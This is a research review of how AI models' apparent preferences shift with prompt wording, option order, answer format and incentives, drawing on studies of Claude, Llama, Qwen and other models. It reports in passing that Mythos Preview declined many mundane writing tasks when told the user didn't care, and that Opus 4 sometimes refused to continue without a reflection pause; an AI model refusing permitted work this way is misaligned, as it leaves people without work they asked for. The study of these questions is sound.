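| "Do whatever you would like to do." | 38 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| "It is entirely up to you what you do." | 35 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
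| "No task has been assigned to you." | 17 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The models differ clearly under every wording. But Llama produced something nearly twice as often after one of the last two wordings as after the other, though the two mean almost the same thing. The gap is in the same direction in all four workplaces, and sampling noise alone would create one that wide only about once in a thousand comparisons. Qwen rarely produced anything, but its reasoning changed with the wording. In the education workplace, the share of runs in which it said it needed an instruction was 60% under the original prompt, "Do what you want.", 0% under one rewording and 100% under the other.

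When the researchers repeated "Do what you want." unchanged in one workplace, with 15 runs per model, Llama's rate rose from 53% to 100%. Chance would rarely produce such a large rise, so something else may have changed between the two batches, perhaps how the provider ran the model. The paper reports Llama's rise from 53% with the original wording to 80–100% with its two paraphrases as an effect of wording, but the rate rose at least as much with no rewording. The comparison between the four rewordings is more reliable, provided that they ran under the same conditions.

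Telling the agents more about the situation had surprisingly little effect on how often they produced something. With the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing.", the nine models available for both comparisons produced something in 19% of runs, against 17% under the open prompts. When all ten models were explicitly asked for a summary, the rate rose to 86%. The overall rate was also similar whether the agents were in a workplace (19%) or a nearly empty folder (16%), but Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22 percentage points higher in the workplace and Llama's was 15 points lower.

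### How open output becomes a category

All these percentages depend on which categories the researchers chose and on how a person, a model or a fixed rule applied them.

Broad categories can hide the effect of rewording. Suppose one invitation leads to 40 essays on consciousness, 30 on memory and 30 poems, and a paraphrase leads to 10, 60 and 30. If both kinds of essay count as "its own nature", the total is 70 for each wording and the paraphrase seems to have had no effect. Similarly, Kozachek and Srivastava correctly report that each model kept its "outcome class" under every rewording. The files Llama wrote were always boilerplate, but the rate at which it produced them ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the wording.

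Under the "see what needs doing" prompt, Llama produced something in 60% of runs, yet 88% of the same runs counted as idle. The two figures are compatible because a run counts as producing something if the agent makes something or sets itself a task in any turn, but counts as idle if the agent writes no file. A change in wording could therefore raise one figure without affecting the other.

Narrow categories have the opposite problem, because testing more of them gives more chances to find a difference that isn't there. In the study of topic-neutral prompts, a model invented its own labels, producing 123 categories with at least 50 samples each. If a researcher tested each category for an effect of wording at the usual 5% threshold, about six would show one by chance. The labelling models also disagreed, mostly about whether texts belonged to medicine or biology, or to computer science or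 mathematics. A rewording that produced more of these borderline texts could therefore change how they were labelled and seem to have changed their subject.

The boundaries between Szeider's patterns also depend on how the researcher sorts the runs. In one run, Grok built a framework for simulating emotions, and Szeider counted the run as a project. A researcher who sorted by subject instead of working style might have grouped it with the philosophical runs.

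Counting words avoids judgements of this sort, but researchers still have to choose which statistic to report. Anthropic counted emoji in 200 of Claude's self-conversations and found an average of 15 spiral emoji per conversation, or 3,000 in total. One conversation contained 2,725 of them, and only 16.5% of the conversations contained any. A reader who saw only the average could mistake an occasional behaviour for a habit.

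People and models agree more on some kinds of labels than on others. In a check by seven practitioners, Kozachek and Srivastava found close agreement between people and a model on simple labels such as exploration, with a kappa above 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kappa fell to 0.41 for how substantial an agent's work was, and two people rating the same run agreed even less. Wang and colleagues had 20 models label features of the questions in their forced-choice experiment, and overall agreement was 0.57 on a similar scale. When comparing wordings, it is safest to fix the categories beforehand, hide the wording from the labeller, and report the results at both a coarse and a fine level.

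### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have tested many paraphrases of a free-time invitation on current leading models, with repeated runs of each paraphrase. Kozachek and Srivastava come closest, but their paraphrase test covers two small models that did little of substance, and they do not claim to measure preferences. With ten runs per combination, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 31 percentage points either way, so only very large effects can be detected in a single workplace. Wang and colleagues tested far more models, with 20 essays and 20 computer sessions from each, but never reworded either of their two invitations.

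Studies that use a single wording can show that models respond differently to that prompt, but not that the difference would persist with another. GPT-5 might keep choosing projects and Claude philosophy across twenty differently worded invitations, or a more businesslike invitation might lead Claude to build a database. We also can't attribute the contrast between Claude's conversations with itself and its sessions in Szeider's loop to wording, because the tools, the partner and the length changed as well.

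The missing experiment would need many runs but no new technique. An 80% chance of detecting that a paraphrase raises an activity from 40% to 60% of runs would take about 97 runs per wording. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 356. Kozachek and Srivastava paid roughly five cents per run, so testing 20 paraphrases on ten models, with 100 runs each, would cost about $1,000, though the leading models would cost more. The runs for different wordings should alternate, and the original wording should appear throughout, so that a change in how the provider runs the model isn't mistaken for an effect of the paraphrase.

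## Does the order of the options change the choice?

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list. In recent large models the effect is often small, but on some kinds of question a few of them reverse their choice most of the time when the options swap places. Nearly all the evidence comes from investments, moral dilemmas, exam questions and hypothetical events. Only one of the studies below, in which models planned stories, comes close to testing a choice of activity.

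### Position and label

A model may favour a position, such as the top of the list, or a label, such as the letter A. The usual test swaps the contents of the options and leaves the letters in place. In a social bias test described in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a model called Laya chose A with a probability of 0.83 when A meant poor people and 0.84 when A meant rich people. The content had little influence, but if A came first both times, the swap can't show whether the model favoured the letter or the position.

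To find out, a researcher also has to move the letters. Suppose the options are a poem and a spreadsheet:

| Layout | A model that always picks the first option | A model that always picks A | A model that prefers the poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: poem, B: spreadsheet | Poem | Poem | Poem |
| A: spreadsheet, B: poem | Spreadsheet | Spreadsheet | Poem |
| B: poem, A: spreadsheet | Poem | Spreadsheet | Poem |
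| B: spreadsheet, A: poem | Spreadsheet | Poem | Poem |

When A is listed first, a model that always picks the first option gives the same answers as one that always picks A. Researchers can distinguish the two by listing B first or by changing the labels. If a model still favours the first option when A and B are replaced with X and Y, or with random codes, the letter A isn't the cause.

Models' sensitivity to option order first became well known through multiple-choice exams. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka showed that reordering the options could change a model's answers. Zheng and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), moved the option letters between positions. According to the summary in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the letter affected the answers more than the position did.

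Newer models seem less biased towards particular letters. When *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* measured the effects of letter and position separately, changing which letter stood for which answer made no difference, and in the initial screening the first-listed answer gained only 2.1 percentage points. The exception was gpt-5-mini, which favoured different positions in different answer formats. It favoured the first-listed answer by up to 15.8 points when it restated its view in its own words, but the last-listed one by up to 12.9 points in a forced choice and 23.3 points in a yes/no question. A correction based on one answer format could therefore increase the bias in another.

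### A worked example

Researchers usually deal with order effects by asking each question equally often in both orders and averaging the results, which they call counterbalancing. Here is how four models might choose between the poem and the spreadsheet:

| Model | Picks the poem when it is first | Picks the poem when it is second | Average | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the poem and towards first place | 90% | 40% | 65% | 50 points |
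| Leans towards the poem only | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Has no leaning at all | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The first and second models have the same average, and so do the third and fourth. A model that ignores the tasks gets the same average as one that finds them equally attractive.

The preference and the effect of first place can be estimated together, as Wang and colleagues did by adding a position term to their Bradley–Terry scoring. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 2.20 for 90% and −0.41 for 40%. The midpoint, 0.90, is the preference for the poem, and half the distance between them, 1.30, is the effect of first place. On the Elo scale, these are about 156 and 226 points, so position matters more than preference. Without the position effect, the model would choose the poem 71% of the time. The plain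 average of 65% understates the preference because the preference changes the choice less often when the position effect is strong.

### One investment choice and 30 models

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. Thirty models chose between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon for judging the options, from one month to 50 years. Each model answered 960 prompts, which covered every combination of ten horizon conditions (nine horizons and none), three larger rewards, eight framings, two option orders and two sets of labels.

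Order stability is the share of matched pairs of prompts in which the model made the same choice in both orders. Label stability is the same measure after a change from a/b to x/y, with everything else fixed. At each horizon there are 48 pairs per model for either measure. These are some of the results for order stability:

| Horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
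|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

For most model families, order bias peaked at horizons of one to five years, where only the six-month option can pay out in time. For the Claude family, it peaked at 20 to 50 years. Label stability was almost perfect for most models when the horizon matched one of the two payment dates, but for several families it dipped between one and five years, as order stability did. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the labels made almost no difference, so its instability came from picking whichever option came first.

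Sampling noise can't explain the lowest figures. If order had no effect, random sampling would still produce the same choice in both orders at least half the time, so a stability of 0% or 6% means that the order reversed the choice. GPT-5.4's 73% is weaker evidence of an order effect. At that horizon, it picked the long-term option 82% of the time, and random sampling at that rate in both orders would produce matching choices about 70% of the time.

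When the question gives no time horizon, neither option is wrong, so it is more like a choice between harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the long-term option 96% of the time when it came second and 92% when it came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 100% and 23% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 94% and 17%. Their averages, 62% and 55%, suggest a mild preference for the long-term option, but both models mostly picked whichever option came second. Order therefore had a large effect on two models, one of them released in 2026, and almost none on a third from the same company.

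### Size and training

More capable models usually have smaller order effects. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tested 18 models that handle both images and text, and found a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and the rate at which reordering changed the answer. That rate averaged 17% for the best models from three frontier families and 36% for the best models from four open-weight families, though these figures cover reordered documents and images as well as answer options. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, order effects again tended to be larger for smaller models, but frontier models were also affected, and reordering changed Grok 4's scores more than sampling noise did.

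The same pattern appears in matters of taste. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for features such as a minibar. Swapping the order of the two alternatives left the estimates for three larger models similar, though all three still had some order bias. For smaller models, the bias was so strong that the researchers couldn't fit a statistical model to their choices.

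Model size explains only part of the order effect. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, a fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed 13% to 25% of its answers when the options swapped places, depending on the category of question. An untuned 9-billion-parameter model changed 40% to 67%, about as many as a model a tenth of its size. Small models also give less consistent answers even when the order stays the same. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each exam question ten times. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters typically answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, even at low temperature, so some of the apparent order effect in small models may be sampling noise.

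Option order also tends to have a larger effect when there are more options. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options in classification tasks given to Qwen3-8B. The model changed about 5% of its answers with two options and between 17% and 19% with 20. Shuffling the options in ten-option exam questions changed 27.7% of the answers from the newer GPT-6 Luna, although it answered identically when the researchers sent the same request again. Most activity experiments offer two tasks at a time, so order should affect their results less.

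### Does a repeated letter mean indifference?

Huang and colleagues confirmed Ok and colleagues' finding that order matters most when options are nearly tied. They had Qwen3-8B judge each option alone, so that order couldn't affect the judgements, and converted these into probabilities as a measure of certainty. They then shuffled the full list of 20 options. The answer changed in more than a third of cases when the leading option had a probability below 0.8, and in 7% of cases when it had a probability of at least 0.999.

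In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that always picking A, or always picking B, is a way models have learned to express indifference when they have to choose. Their experiments compared 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks A is scored as split 50–50 between the two states. The ratings behind their claim that larger models have coherent preferences depend on treating such answers as indifference.

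Their clearest example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o took the car over $1,000 and took $10,000 over the car, whichever option came first. At $3,000 it answered A in both orders, so its choice changed with the order. They also found that pooling the two orders made the fitted preferences better at predicting choices held back from the fitting.

The car example shows that GPT-4o responds to what the options contain. It doesn't show that the model was indifferent at $3,000, because a slight preference for the car would produce the same answers if the pull towards A were stronger. The improved predictions don't show indifference either. Averaging removes a constant pull whatever its cause, so it should also help with a model that has weak but definite preferences. A finer test would raise the sum in small steps and record the range over which the model keeps answering A.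 Treating those answers as ties would do little harm if the range were narrow, but a range from $1,500 to $8,000 would mean that the pull was hiding preferences that matter.

A more direct test of indifference would include an option for no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) did this for moral dilemmas by adding "Equal" and "Depends" to the two possible actions. If models chose "Equal" for the pairs where they otherwise pick the same letter in both orders, the case for indifference would be much stronger.

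Some evidence suggests that order can affect the choice even when the options aren't tied. In the investment study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 kept picking the first option at horizons of one to five years whether the long-term reward was $100,000 or $500,000. A fivefold increase should have broken a tie. However, the model may be insensitive to the size of the reward, since the amount hardly changed its choices at other horizons.

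Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, provide a stronger objection. They gave nine models 18 value dilemmas in Korean, 20 times in each order, and called a dilemma "locked" if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders. They also calculated how far the choices departed from an even split, from 0 for a perfect balance to 1 for the same option every time. For two models, the results depended heavily on how the researchers gained access to them:

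| Model and access | Locked dilemmas | Departure from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, subscription client | 61% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct access | 39% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct access with reasoning enabled | 22% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, client with a limited budget | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct access with reasoning enabled | 22% | 0.63 |

A model that chose letters at random would appear locked on about 34% of the dilemmas, so rates of 22% are no sign of a remaining lock. The choices became much more one-sided under the other forms of access, whereas they should have stayed close to an even split if the repeated letters had meant stable indifference. Reasoning might create a preference that didn't exist before, and Won and colleagues don't claim that the later answers reveal the models' true values. But the results show that a repeated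 letter can come from the set-up, so it isn't safe to assume that the model is indifferent.

### What averaging repairs and what it hides

Averaging over both orders keeps a task from getting a higher rating just because it came first more often. For pairs, Huang and colleagues used it to reduce the share of changed answers from about 5% to below 1%. With 20 options, there are far too many orders to test, so they averaged over 20 rotations of the list, and shuffling still changed 10% to 11% of the answers.

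But the average doesn't show how strong the order effect was, so Won and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of locked items and examining the other items separately. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) points out that an average order effect for a whole test isn't enough, because a pull towards the first option on some questions can cancel a pull towards the second on others. A measurement can also stay consistent when the prompt is reworded but change when the answers are reordered. The same study measured how much a user's stated opinion changed a model's answer to each question. For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, these effects correlated across questions at 0.92 between two wordings of the opinion, but at −0.01 between the two answer orders.

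Balancing the order does not make a model's choices consistent either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas and facts, using both orders, four wordings and random labels. Some choices formed cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Even with the wording and order fixed, the choices were more inconsistent than random variation around one ranking could explain. Averaging such choices into ratings would hide these inconsistencies.

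Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to make choices about its own circumstances, presenting the options in both orders, and found a flip rate of 8%. A model that always picked the same position would have a flip rate of 50%, so position alone could have decided at most about 16% of the pairs.

The study closest to a choice of activity is *Style over Story*, in which Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six commercial models plan stories by selecting from 200 constraints, shuffled for every run. In the main condition, each model picked 20 constraints, and the models chose constraints on style 1.78 times as often as constraints on events. Position can't explain that difference, because shuffling gives both kinds the same chance of a favourable place. It may have made the difference look smaller, though, since picks based on place in the list would dilute the preference for style. If the researchers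 kept the shuffled lists, they could measure the order effect without running the models again by checking where the chosen constraints appeared.

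## Do choosing from a list, answering freely and doing the task agree?

Models tend to avoid harmful requests whether they choose from a list, answer freely or do the task. The methods agree much less on harmless activities. The answer format changes the size of the ratings, and the tasks a model favours on a list can be only weakly related to how it spends free time. Its stated preferences also only partly predict what it does.

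### Twelve tasks in two answer formats

One researcher tested the answer format directly by having GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 12. Ten were the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated tasks Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4, and the other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The researcher worded the question five ways for every pair, and the models chose tasks without doing them.

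In the free-form version, the model could write a reply of several hundred words, and a second model identified which task it had chosen, if any. In the structured-output version, the model had to name one of the two tasks in a fixed data format. The researcher computed Bradley–Terry ratings for each format and set the rating of "Do nothing" to zero.

Tasks that rated above "Do nothing" in one format also did so in the other, and these were the same tasks for both models. But the ratings often differed a good deal in size, and for some tasks the confidence intervals from the two formats didn't overlap.

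Part of the difference comes from refusals. When both tasks were harmful, the models often declined to choose if they could answer freely, and a refusal adds nothing to the ratings. Suppose a model chooses any harmless task over one involving a lethal virus or a home-made opioid, but refuses to choose between those two. Its free-form answers can't show which of them it dislikes more. If it had to pick, it might choose the opioid 70% of the time, which would place the opioid 147 Elo points above the virus. The free-form answers also can't show how far below the harmless tasks either should be rated, because the lower the rating of a task that never wins, the better it fits the data. This is why the free-form ratings of disliked tasks had such wide confidence intervals.

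Little can be concluded from those 147 points. When Haiku had to choose between denying the Holocaust and spreading extremism through schools, it refused both, saying that it had no hidden preference between bad options and that the requests looked like a test. If a model in that position must pick one, the order of the options could easily decide which. Forcing a choice therefore gives a fuller ranking, but the order of the lowest-ranked options may mean very little.

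Refusals don't explain the whole difference, because some ratings disagreed clearly between formats even though wide confidence intervals make that harder. The researcher suggested that free-form answers give the model more room to reason before choosing. The zero point may also have moved, since a model that can refuse in words may pick "Do nothing" less often, which would raise every other rating. Having the model reason first and then give a structured answer would show how much the reasoning matters.

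The agreement about which tasks beat "Do nothing" is weak evidence of stability. The tasks came from the two ends of another model's ranking, so a model only had to prefer inventing a sea creature to doing nothing, and doing nothing to causing a pandemic. Most real requests fall between these extremes. With only two small models and 12 tasks, the experiment can't show whether the answer format changes how models rank ordinary tasks.

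The researcher also had the models choose between sequences of two tasks, using structured output only. A sequence's rating correlated with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, which suggests that the ratings carry some information beyond the original pairs. The exception was Haiku's opt-out, which rated below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. So Haiku might choose a poem over doing nothing, but doing nothing over a poem followed by an art project. A zero point measured with single tasks may therefore not hold for longer work.

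### Favourite tasks and free time

Claude Opus 4's favourite tasks included writing a guide to building a cheap water filter, but when two copies of the model talked freely, they nearly always turned to consciousness. This mismatch is the basis of one argument that the model wasn't seeking out its "spiritual bliss" state. If Claude steered conversations towards what it prefers, two copies with complete freedom should end up designing water filters, because the model's choices show a clear preference for that task and no comparable preference for bliss. Claude did call the state joyous, but that is different from steering towards it, and Claude would probably describe many other states that a researcher could construct the same way.

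The argument is good evidence that task ratings are a poor guide to what a model does without a task. It is less convincing about whether the ratings or the behavior without a task reveals the model's preference. Opus 4 could choose only among the tasks on offer, and nothing suggests that these included a long talk with a copy of itself. Designing a water filter also makes sense when someone needs clean water, but two copies talking to each other have no such need. Finally, a conversation develops one turn at a time. If each copy prefers to answer warmth with slightly more warmth, thirty replies could produce a conversation that neither would have picked from a list.

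Later models allow a better comparison because Anthropic reported both kinds of test for several of them in the Mythos Preview card. For the free conversations, it ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of each model, varying the wording of the invitation.

| Model | Among its highest-rated tasks | Most common subject in free conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ethical dilemmas, debugging, mathematical proofs | The conversation itself (50%) |
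| Claude Opus 4.6 | High-stakes practical help, inventing worlds, expert explanations | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Ethical dilemmas, introspection, inventing worlds and languages | Uncertainty (50%), mostly about its own experience |

Mythos Preview is the only model whose highest-rated tasks and free conversations have an obvious subject in common. One of its highest-rated tasks was to describe its closest equivalent to having a word on the tip of its tongue, and its free conversations usually opened with questions about what the two copies were experiencing. Haiku 4.5 could have proposed a proof to its partner, but it mostly talked about the conversation itself. Some conversations began with a small task the copies had invented, but Anthropic found that the copies dropped it within a few turns.

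How often a model does something in an open setting can also be a misleading measure of what it prefers. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies ended up discussing their inability to finish, coherently but in circles. The requirement to keep replying for 30 turns is a more likely cause than a preference for such discussions.

The choice of categories also affects how similar the models look. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's. A broader category, such as "its own inner life", would also have included Mythos Preview's uncertainty about its experience and made the two models look much more alike.

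Researchers could combine the two methods by recording what a model does after it picks "Do anything you like" from a pair, because that option is an open invitation within a forced choice. They could also add a conversation with another copy of the model to the list of tasks. If Opus 4 regularly chose that conversation over the water filter task, the mismatch would largely disappear.

### What Mythos Preview says it likes

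Eleos AI Research, an outside group, held 259 interviews with two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview and also ran automated tests. According to the summary in Anthropic's system card, the model was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred. Among harmless tasks, however, its stated preferences only weakly predicted which ones it chose to perform. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

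The restriction to harmless tasks matters because, as with the reworded questions, consistent answers about sabotage could otherwise hide disagreement about whether the model would rather write a story or tidy a spreadsheet.

The summary doesn't include a figure for how weak the prediction was, and some of the weakness could be noise. If the choices among harmless tasks were so close that ratings from two identical runs correlated at only 0.5, even reports that matched the underlying preferences exactly would correlate with either run at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. But noise is a poor explanation for the difference between what the model said about creative work and what it picked, because a real liking for such work should still show up in its choices over many tasks.

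In Anthropic's own tournament, by contrast, Mythos Preview's description of itself matched its choices. The model said it was drawn to philosophical work that combines several fields, and it tended to choose difficult, complex tasks. Inventing a language was among the kinds of work it preferred most, but its preference weakened considerably when Anthropic reduced the task to writing a simple vocabulary list.

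Both findings may be correct, since Eleos tested earlier versions of the model and may have used quite different tasks. The procedure could also matter, because a model that reasons about two tasks immediately before picking one will tend to give reasons that match its choice. A general statement about liking creative work, made in a separate conversation, has no such connection to the choice. Anthropic's casual version of the question required no work but still gave ratings similar to the standard version's, so a hypothetical choice between two particular tasks may predict the real choice better than the model's description of its tastes.

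Eleos also found a case in which the model's compliance was misleading. Mythos Preview said that it would do certain kinds of work only reluctantly, and one of the two versions gave relentlessly positive corporate writing as an example. When told to write such text, the model did so without protest. But when Eleos told it that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, though it did not do the same with other mundane work. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, and a request normally implies that someone wants the result. Without that reason to comply, the model behaved as what it had said would suggest.

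This doesn't make the model's reports reliable in general. The later Claude Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asked Anthropic to verify them.

### Letters in four rooms

Tagliabue and Dung compared what models said with what they did in a simulated building. They first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet what they would like to talk about, then filled one room with 20 letters about the themes each model had named most often. A second room held 20 coding problems, a third held 20 repetitive jobs, such as making lists, and a fourth held 20 letters that criticized or belittled the model. They moved the contents between rooms from session to session so that a habit of entering Room 1 wouldn't look like an interest in the letters there.

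Each session began with a tour that showed the model the opening words of the letters. The model could then enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway, or wait and think. It answered every letter it read. Each model completed ten sessions without further rules, ten with entry fees and ten with rewards.

The fees and rewards applied only after the model had read four letters. With fees, the model received 200 coins and paid 20 to enter the room with its favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive jobs, and 2 for criticism. With rewards, it started with no coins and earned 2 for entering the room with its favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive jobs, and 20 for criticism. The table shows the average number of letters read per session:

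| Model | Letters read | No coins | Entry fees | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Favourite topics | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| | Criticism | 2.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Favourite topics | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| | Criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Favourite topics | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| | Criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

(For Opus 4 with entry fees, the paper gives an average of 4.0 critical letters, but its ten individual sessions average 4.4.)

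Without coins, Opus 4 read 42% of its letters in the room with its favourite topics, and Sonnet 4 read 55%. Reading equally from all four rooms would give 25%, and none of the 20 sessions fell below that. These two models' stated preferences therefore matched their behaviour. Sonnet 3.7 read only 26% of its letters in that room, which Tagliabue and Dung interpret as no apparent preference.

The choice of first room suggests that Sonnet 3.7 did have a mild preference. The models made this choice before the coin rules applied, so all 30 sessions per model can be used. Opus 4 started with its favourite topics in 23 sessions, Sonnet 4 in 26 and Sonnet 3.7 in 16. Choosing at random, Sonnet 3.7 would have done so in at least 16 sessions less than once in a thousand times. It usually started with the topics it had named but then read roughly equally in all the rooms, so whether its actions match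 its words depends on whether one counts the first choice or the later reading.

Tagliabue and Dung interpret the entry-fee results as a sign that Opus 4's preference persisted under economic pressure. It still read the most letters about its favourite topics, even though that room cost ten times as much to enter as the room with criticism. But the pressure was weak, because the coins had no other stated use and one fee let the model read any number of letters in the room. In the eight sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins. It also did arithmetic poorly and sometimes acted as though it had run out of money. Sonnet 4 didn't understand that it could stay in a room it had paid for, so its move away from its favourite topics may reflect confusion as much as a weak preference.

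Rewards had a stronger effect. Opus 4's share of letters from its favourite room fell to 33% on average and ranged from 7% to 58%, so ten sessions are too few to tell whether it still favoured that room or read equally from all of them. The other two models read more criticism than anything else, but much of their activity involved no reading. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, which would take more than 50 entries to the room with criticism. It read fewer than six letters there per session, so counting entries would overstate its interest in criticism.

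Even the agreement in the sessions without coins may reflect a general preference for open discussion rather than for the favourite topics, because the alternatives were code, chores and insults. Adding a room of letters about another model's favourite topics, or about subjects the model had rarely named, would show whether the particular topics mattered.

Small changes to the prompt affected these sessions too. Sonnet 3.7 usually stopped exploring after five to seven minutes and claimed it had answered everything. In trial runs, Tagliabue and Dung added a line with the number of letters it had read out of the 20 in a room, and it then finished each room before moving on. When they mentioned the total of 80 letters instead, it took this as an instruction to read them all. They dropped both lines, but either one would have changed the model's apparent preference without mentioning any topic.

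Opus 4 also stopped often to reflect, which counting letters doesn't measure and a list of reading tasks wouldn't include. It described these pauses as a way to take in what it had read, and at times refused to continue without one.

### A well-being scale with irrelevant additions

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave the same three models, and an open model called Hermes 3, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure human well-being. It has 42 statements about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, which the model rates from 1 to 7, and half of them are worded negatively. Total scores range from 42 to 294. Tagliabue and Dung put each statement to a fresh copy of the model and repeated the questionnaire about 20 times in each version. The statements stayed the same, but most versions added something irrelevant to the prompt. The average scores were:

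| Addition to the prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Put the reply in a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| End sentences with a mathematical symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Put a flower emoji after every word | 199 | 175 | Too many refusals | 183 |
| First judge a dialogue for a newspaper | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
| Assume a dislike of cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

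Sampling noise can't explain most of these changes. Opus 4's total had a standard deviation of about 5 points when the same prompt was repeated, but asking for a code block raised the total by 26 points, or about 0.6 of a point per statement on the seven-point scale. The largest change was 43 points, for Sonnet 3.7 after the dialogue, which is about one point per statement.

Within each version, however, a model's answers were mostly coherent. A model that said it had firm opinions didn't also agree that others easily influenced it. Tagliabue and Dung compare this to a radio, where a slight turn of the dial switches to a different station that is just as clear.

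Part of the pattern may simply reflect how often the models gave neutral answers. A model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to every statement would score 168, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Hermes 3 all scored within ten points of that without an extra instruction. Neutral answers are also perfectly coherent. Adding an instruction may make a model hedge less and give more of the mildly positive answers it would otherwise have withheld. Tagliabue and Dung published the individual answers, so anyone could check whether the number of neutral ones fell.

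Comparisons between models were more stable than the scores. Sonnet 3.7 scored highest in every version with usable answers, though with the mathematical symbols its lead over Opus 4 was only a fraction of a point. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 changed places in two of the six versions. Tagliabue and Dung trusted the rooms more than the questionnaire, because the rooms let them compare what a model says with something it does.

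### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether models put more effort into getting things they want, as people usually do. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved or different policies, and their choices produced consistent rankings. Each model was then told that it was entering a writing competition and that, if its entry won, a sponsor would bring about an outcome from the top or bottom third of its own ranking. For example, a winning essay on bike lanes might save 60 giant pandas.

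The models wrote persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged pairs of entries, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts. No model wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks for an outcome it preferred. Even when the models could save 1,000 human lives, they wrote no better than in a competition with nothing at stake.

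The result would mean little if the models always wrote as well as they could. The researchers had ruled out standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding for that reason, because urging the models to try harder didn't improve their scores. On the writing tasks, it did. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved the essays and grant summaries. Harmful outcomes, such as funding research into weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, made the writing worse overall. The researchers also measured 59 features of the texts and counted how many changed in the direction that the judges favoured:

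| What the prompt added | Features that changed in the favoured direction |
|---|---|
| An appeal to try harder | 88% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 66% |
| A preferred outcome | 53% |
| A harmful outcome | 41% |

Chance alone would give about 50%, so a preferred outcome had no visible effect.

A commenter objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The author replied that adding harmful outcomes to the same prompts did change the writing, and that when the models reasoned before answering, they seemed to believe the scenario much more often than they doubted it. This is a fair answer, though a model trained to avoid harm might react to a mention of bioweapons even if it didn't believe the story.

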